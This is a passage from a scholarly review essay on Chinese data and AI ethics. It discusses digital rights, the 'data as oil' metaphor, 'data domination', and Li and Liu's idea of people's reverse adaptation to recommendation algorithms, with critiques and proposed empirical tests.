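Finally, Liu asks whether digital rights could count as basic rights that China's constitution protects without listing them. To qualify, they would have to express human dignity and be indispensable to a person's life and development. Liu grants that informational self-determination, a person's power to decide about their own data, expresses dignity and can be a basic right, but holds that data property, data privacy and other digital rights do not qualify. These can remain in civil law, where the Civil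 Code already lets people consult, copy, correct and delete their personal information.

Li can accept most of this. A "rights-based data ethics" does not require a fourth generation, and the right that Liu grants is close to the one that Li and Tang made the basis of privacy. Li and Tang also avoid the problem with the information person. Their principle of respect protects the human being whom the data concern, so the rights belong to that person and not to the data.

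Liu is less convincing on which rights are indispensable. Liu grants that informational self-determination can be a basic right, but later lists informational autonomy with education, health care and work among the rights that are not indispensable, which seems inconsistent. Liu's own example of the hiring algorithm also counts against this classification, because people who cannot challenge the data about them may not get the job. The civil-law remedy has a practical weakness, since it leaves one user to sue a very large company.

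Liu's warning against inflating rights still applies, because calling every interest in data a right causes trouble when those rights conflict, for example when one patient's right to privacy hinders research that would help others. Li's five principles of 2000 were not ranked, and it is unclear whether the later papers rank them.

### Wang Chen on data as oil

Wang Chen (2026), a Marxist scholar at Hangzhou Dianzi University, writes about a different ideology of data in *“数据石油论”隐喻叙事的三重逻辑批判*. Clive Humby, a British mathematician who worked on the customer club of the supermarket chain Tesco, said in 2006 that data is the new oil. Wang argues that this comparison helps companies take what belongs to others.

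Oil formed underground without human help, whereas people produce data by living and working, so the word "refining" hides the labour of users and data workers. Calling data a natural "resource" suggests that it has no owner, much as European colonisers declared inhabited land to be nobody's. Once companies control the equipment, from chips and networks to apps, they can monopolise the data as Standard Oil monopolised refining. Wang Chen proposes that the people own, share and govern data in common.

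Wang Chen does not cite Li, but the argument shows that a criticism of dataism could, like the paper of 2000, leave out money. Refuting a company's philosophy will not stop it from collecting profitable data. The two criticisms are compatible, however. Bezerra (2024), in *A ideologia dos dados*, draws on both van Dijck and Marx and treats dataism as an ideology that serves the economic interests of big technology companies. Wang Chen also shares Li's difficulty with evidence and concedes that most people who compare data to oil mean only that it is important.

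Li's best reply is that common ownership does not settle how people may use the data. A hospital's records could belong to the whole nation, and an official could still look up a neighbour's illness. The patient needs a right against the public as well as against a company, and the permission principle provides one. Wang Chen's position seems to need such rights too, and Wang fears that comparing data to oil will lead people to stop claiming their "data rights". The call for sharing also resembles dataism in that both favour letting data move. Li's rights would determine which data people may keep out of a commons.

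*Federated data as a commons* (Calzati 2022) starts from a comparison of the European Union with China and looks for a third way between approaches centred on the individual and those centred on the collective. Li and Wang Chen would probably have to compromise on something similar, with common control over some data and individual vetoes over the rest. The hard cases would be records like the genetic sample, which concern several people who may disagree.

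### "Data domination"

In *现代性视角下“数据宰制”的解析与消解* (2025), Wen Chengwei and Wang Yangpeng of Northeastern University in Shenyang describe "data domination" (数据宰制), in which people come to depend on data technology until it arranges their lives and may dissolve their autonomy. They see it as dataism's revolt against modernity in the realm of ideas and as data power out of control in practice. They cite the 2019 paper and Li's book from the same year, *数据伦理与算法伦理* ("Data Ethics and Algorithm Ethics").

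As a remedy, they propose joining the rationality of data technology with humanism (人本主义), the word Li and Huang use for their own data ethics, and constraining data power with institutional rules. Such rules would address part of Wang Chen's complaint, because they can restrain a company whatever its managers believe.

Wen and Wang call data domination the inevitable result of modern technical reason. This makes the remedy harder to believe in, because neither humanism nor regulation can prevent something inevitable. If a legislature can in fact prevent data domination, then the outcome depends on choices about law and business, and Wen and Wang's explanation should give those choices more weight.

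## Artificial intelligence and people's adaptation to algorithms

Wen and Wang fear that data technology will come to arrange people's lives. Li has a similar worry about algorithms but pays more attention to how people change themselves. In the 2025 paper with Liu Mengdi, a doctoral student in philosophy at Dalian, Li describes "reverse adaptation" (反向适应), in which people adjust their aims and habits to suit a technology that should suit them. The paper is the best-documented of Li's writings on AI.

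### The book series and Li's other work on AI

Li edits a Science Press series on the ethics of the internet, big data and AI. According to Dalian University of Technology, Li said at the launch in Haikou that the series would publish essays and monographs and suggest ways to govern these technologies. Its advisers include engineers from the national academies and Wang Feiyue, a vice-chairman of the Chinese automation society, as well as ethicists such as Wan Junren. Li had asked for this mix of engineers and ethicists at Zhangjiajie, though a series' advisers don't necessarily debate each other.

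Li also edited the volume 人工智能与大数据伦理 ("The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data"). No record of its date, parts or contributors was found, so it is unclear which chapters are Li's. Li reportedly also wrote a paper with Sun Baoxue, probably in 2018, about giving AI a "conscience" and about four dimensions of AI ethics, but the paper's existence is unconfirmed. Sun published a paper on the ethics and risks of AI algorithms in 2019.

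Li's view of fairness is known only second-hand, through Xu Meng, a doctoral student at Wuhan University who cites a 2025 paper on algorithmic injustice by Li Lun and Zhang Xiaoyan. Xu gives no affiliation for this Li Lun, who is probably the Dalian philosopher. According to Xu, Li and Zhang want algorithms to promote social justice, and think this requires finding the causes of injustice and treating each type differently. That seems right. If a face-recognition system fails on people who were rare in its training photographs, its makers can add more photographs of them. But if an insurer charges more in poor districts because this is profitable, more data will not help, and someone has to decide whether to allow it.

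Li's view on who is responsible for harm caused by algorithms is unknown, but others in China have addressed the question. Hou Naizhen's selective survey of Chinese AI ethics from 2017 to early 2021, *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (2022), reports that Duan Weiwen distinguishes the responsibility of an artificial agent's designers from that of its controllers.

Most scholars in Hou's survey ask what a machine is or how it should behave. For example, JeeLoo Liu proposes Confucian rules for robots, under which a self-driving car protects its passengers because that is its role. Wu Tongli objects that the car may sometimes need to put a pregnant pedestrian first. Hou does not cite Li, who examines in a 2025 paper what happens to people who use machines.

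### The argument of 2025

Li and Liu start from the usefulness of algorithms, which increasingly give each person specific advice about what to do. People adjust to this advice without noticing. The algorithms then obscure what people originally wanted and would have chosen, weaken cultural invention, and hinder the balanced development of society. People become absorbed in a fragmented reality and forget how human beings ought to live. They willingly let algorithms reshape them and in the end cannot connect with one another.

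As a remedy, Li and Liu propose an ethical attitude in which people reflect on reverse adaptation, go beyond it, and aim for a good life of "harmonious resonance" (和谐共鸣).

Li and Liu probably draw on two earlier thinkers for their key terms, though their abstract names neither. The American political theorist Langdon Winner used "reverse adaptation" in the 1970s for people's habit of adjusting their ends to fit the available means. The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa uses "resonance" for a relation in which something in the world moves a person and the person responds. If Li and Liu mean Rosa's resonance, "harmonious" is an odd word to add, because Rosa thinks resonance requires something with a voice of its own, which may contradict us.

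Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue describe a related idea, "reverse value alignment", in *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*. Engineers try to give AI systems human values, but Sun and Wang think that values may also pass from the systems to people, in stages that go from deception to a surrender of authority and then to "reverse colonisation". Li and Liu's claim is easier to defend because it doesn't require an AI system to have any values. A simple rule for ranking videos could change what people want.

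### A student and a video feed

Suppose a student moves to a new city and installs a video app to learn to cook her grandmother's dishes. At first the feed helps by showing her lessons she would not have known how to search for.

The feed also records that she watches short clips of enormous street-food sandwiches to the end and abandons a forty-minute lesson on dumplings, so it shows her more sandwiches. Schultz (2026) notes in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?* that engagement figures and revenue drive most of what people see online, and by those measures the feed is working well. After some months she no longer searches for anything, and when she does cook, she chooses dishes that look good on camera. She has not noticed these changes, which are an example of reverse adaptation.

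Her original wish is now hard to identify, even for her. If someone asked what she likes, she might honestly answer "street food", and her viewing history would support that answer. *算法偏误的公共治理* (Gu Xin and Guo Fenglin, 2025) lists user feedback among the causes of algorithmic bias, along with the algorithm's own logic and the limits of human reason. Here the feed learns from choices it helped produce, so its prediction about the student is partly self-fulfilling.

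The effect on culture comes through the people who make the videos. They see that sandwiches do well and dumplings do not, so they film sandwiches. Fewer people record the slow regional dishes, and the next student finds fewer lessons on them. The current student used to telephone her grandmother to ask about a recipe, and now has no reason to. She and her friends watch different feeds, so they have less to talk about over dinner.

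The early steps are more convincing than the later ones. A feed plausibly changes what one person watches. But the same feed could bring an audience of millions to a village cook with no money for advertising, which would help cultural invention. The student might also meet other people who cook her grandmother's food and become friends with them. To establish the later steps, Li and Liu would need to compare the gains with the losses across many users and many kinds of video.

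### Harmful adaptation and ordinary learning

People have always adapted to their tools. A pianist practises for years until her hands adapt to the keyboard, and she comes to love music that once bored her. Nobody would say the piano dominates her, so Li and Liu need a way to distinguish her case from the student's.

They emphasise that people adapt without noticing, but whether people notice is a poor test of whether adapting harms them. *人机互动中的算法想象* (Huang Xiaoli and Zhou Yijin, 2023), a review of research on what ordinary users believe about algorithms, opens with the title of a shopping post that asks "big data" to push it to "sisters" who need a guide to the Singles' Day sales. The post's writer knew about the algorithm and was trying to use it, but had still learned to write for a machine. Conversely, children pick up the accent of their home town without noticing, and it does them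 no harm.

Losing an "original" wish is not a good test either. The student's wish to cook also came from somewhere, perhaps her grandmother or a television programme. If the feed had shown her pottery and she had become a happy potter, she would have lost that wish but would have little to complain about.

A better question is whether a person would accept the change if she knew how it came about. The pianist would, because she wanted to play well and her teacher was helping her do so. The student might not, once she learned that the app had moved her from dumplings to sandwiches because sandwiches sold more advertising. The case of a driver who relies on satellite navigation and loses her sense of direction is less clear, but she may reasonably accept that loss to get home sooner.

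This test has a weakness, because people who have adapted thoroughly may approve of whatever shaped them. Someone who has forgotten that long cooking lessons exist will not miss them. Asking her again after a month without the feed could partly correct for this.

The test also helps reconcile Li and Liu's descriptions of people as unaware of their adaptation and as willing to let algorithms transform them. The two descriptions are compatible if people willingly accept each recommendation but do not notice the combined effect. In that case, their consent to one video is not consent to the change in their tastes. Li and Tang's permission principle would not reveal this problem if it were applied only to single transactions.

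Li and Liu may have a different standard in mind, since they want to protect people's "essential existence". But people disagree about what is essential to being human. A philosopher who thinks it is reflection would judge the student's evenings differently from one who thinks it is family life. The test of informed acceptance does not require them to agree on what is essential.

### What an attitude can do

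If the student adopts the attitude that Li and Liu recommend, she can decide what she wants before she opens the app, or call her grandmother instead. This has some value, and no regulator can do it for her. But she has only her own resolve to help her resist the engineers the company employs to keep her watching.

Some evidence suggests that worrying about algorithms changes behaviour less than one might hope. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022), in *算法悖论与制度因应*, report a large questionnaire survey of Chinese users. Respondents were very concerned about the risks of algorithms, but the same groups behaved in ways that contradicted their concern, trading it off against the convenience of recommendations. The survey doesn't refute Li and Liu, because concern is not quite the reflective attitude they want, but it suggests that an attitude that depends on willpower will often give way to convenience.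 Li and Tang's faith in self-discipline in 2000 had the same weakness.

Xu and Cheng want people to understand algorithms better, which is similar to what Li and Liu want, but they also want to build good aims into business processes and hold someone accountable. Li's colleagues at Dalian, Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, take a similar position in *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”*. They share the concern that AI may weaken people's natural abilities and the passing down of culture, and they propose to assess decisions in advance, adjust governance as the technology changes, and stop at intervals to reconsider.

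China has also drawn up rules for reviewing AI projects. The "Measures", described in *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (*Xinmin Evening News*, 2025), make universities, hospitals and companies responsible for the ethics of their own AI work. Those with the means are to set up ethics committees. Reviewers are to examine fairness, controllability, transparency, traceable responsibility and staff qualifications.

The student's feed could pass such a review. It may treat all users alike, come with an explanation that it recommends what people watch to the end, and have perfect logs, yet she would still have lost her evenings and her grandmother's recipes. None of the five headings plainly covers the harm that Li and Liu describe. This is probably the best argument for their paper, because a committee can't review something as a harm until someone has persuaded people that it is one.

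In *公众人工智能价值敏感性的测度解析*, Zhang Xueyi, Zhou Zhou and Zheng Yuhan measured which values people are most sensitive to in AI. Transparency came first, followed by fairness, jobs and responsibility, so the public may not raise adaptation to algorithms unprompted.

Design could do more than either attitude or review. In *算法治理中的算法公共性及其实现*, Zhang Haizhu (2023) recommends participatory design, in which many different people help make an algorithm so that it reflects the values of society as a whole. Students who took part might ask for a box in which to say what they came for, and for a feed that stops after an hour. But Zhang is writing about algorithms used by governments, which at least claim to serve the public. A company that sells advertising would lose money from a feed that stops, so it might listen to the students only if a rule required it to.

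### Xu Meng on technical defects

Xu Meng cites Li's paper on algorithmic injustice as an example of work that starts from ethical consequences and neglects how the technology works. In Xu's view, the three defects of machine learning are technical matters before they are moral ones.

The first is dependence on data. The amount, quality and spread of a learning system's examples limit how well it performs, so a self-driving car trained only on motorways will do badly in a city.

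The second is bias. A system cannot predict anything without assumptions. It must treat some features of the data as more important than others to learn, and it needs a standard to rank things. Xu regards most bias of this kind as morally neutral and distinguishes it from discrimination, which occurs when people act on a biased result without examining it.

The third defect is opacity. Deep learning models have so many layers and parameters that even their makers cannot easily trace how a model reached a decision, and publishing the source code would not explain the decision to most people.

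Xu concludes that ethics cannot cure these defects and should instead deal with their consequences. Xu favours "envelopment", Scott Robbins's proposal to restrict where a system operates, what inputs it takes and what outputs it may produce. For instance, a hospital could let a model mark suspicious areas on chest X-rays, but not let it read other images or send a patient home.

Xu is right to ask ethicists to learn how the systems work, as Li did in 2005. Demanding an algorithm with no assumptions is pointless. But the argument moves too quickly between several meanings of "bias". In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Catherine Stinson (2025) separates these meanings and shows how statistical bias can lead to bias that matters morally. The student's feed has to rank videos by something, which is Xu's point, but machine learning doesn't require it to rank them by how long people watch. The company chose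 that standard, and people can criticise the choice without asking for a feed that has no standard.

Some of the defects that Xu treats as inborn also seem to depend partly on people's choices. Every learning system needs data, but the makers of the car trained on motorways can train it in a city, and they are to blame if they sell it to city drivers without doing so. Xu lists trade secrecy among the morally neutral causes of opacity, but a company chooses whether to hide its ranking rule. Even envelopment requires moral judgement, because someone has to decide which mistakes are serious enough to guard against.

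Mao Junxiang and Guo Min (2026), in *迈向算法正义*, take almost the opposite view to Xu. They argue that algorithmic discrimination is produced by society and reflects old inequalities, rather than a new kind caused by technical problems inside the algorithm. They say its causes include inherited discrimination, hidden value preferences, commercial interests and the difficulty of correcting a system once it is running. They want algorithms to take protected characteristics into account, because a system that ignores a disadvantage cannot make up for it.

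Mao and Guo probably go too far in the other direction. A face-recognition system can work poorly for a small minority because its training data included few of their faces, even in a society that treats them well. Li and Zhang's plan to sort injustices by type would suit this mixture of causes better than either general theory. It is also compatible with Xu's advice, since part of studying each type is finding out how much of it engineers can remove.

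### Advice, friendship and loneliness

Li and Liu's most serious claim is that people end up unable to connect with one another. Others in China have made similar claims. Hou reports that in 2018 Zhao Tingyang listed people no longer needing each other among the near-term dangers of AI. Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun (2026), in *社会生产的自动化及其后果*, believe that a society equipped with AI tends towards human relations that have pressure but no density. These are predictions and interpretations that need checking against people's actual friendships.

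A survey could partly test Li and Liu's argument, which begins with people taking advice from AI. It would have to ask people how much of this advice they take and how many close friends they see in person.

If nearly everyone who takes such advice still had a close friend, a strong version of the claim would be wrong. A weaker version could still be true, because someone who went from five close friends to one would still have a close friend. A single survey cannot show such a decline.

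A survey might also find that people who use AI as a friend are lonelier than others. That would seem to support Li and Liu, but it would not show what causes the loneliness. AI friends may take up time that people would otherwise spend with human ones, but it is at least as plausible that lonely people turn to AI because they have nobody else to talk to. Something else could also cause both. For example, moving to another city may leave a boy lonely and with free evenings to chat with an AI. If loneliness comes first, taking the AI friend away could leave a lonely person worse off.

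Such a survey would also measure something different from what Li and Liu describe. An AI friend takes the place of a person, while a feed may weaken friendships without replacing them because it gives each friend different things to watch. If feeds did this to nearly everyone, comparing people who use AI as a friend with people who don't would not reveal it, since both groups would have feeds.

An experiment could come closer to an answer. Researchers could randomly pick some students, turn off personal recommendations on their phones for a term, and compare how often they and the other students eat with friends or call home. This would still miss effects on a whole culture, because the students without feeds would live among people who had them. Switching off the feeds for whole dormitories at a time would be better.
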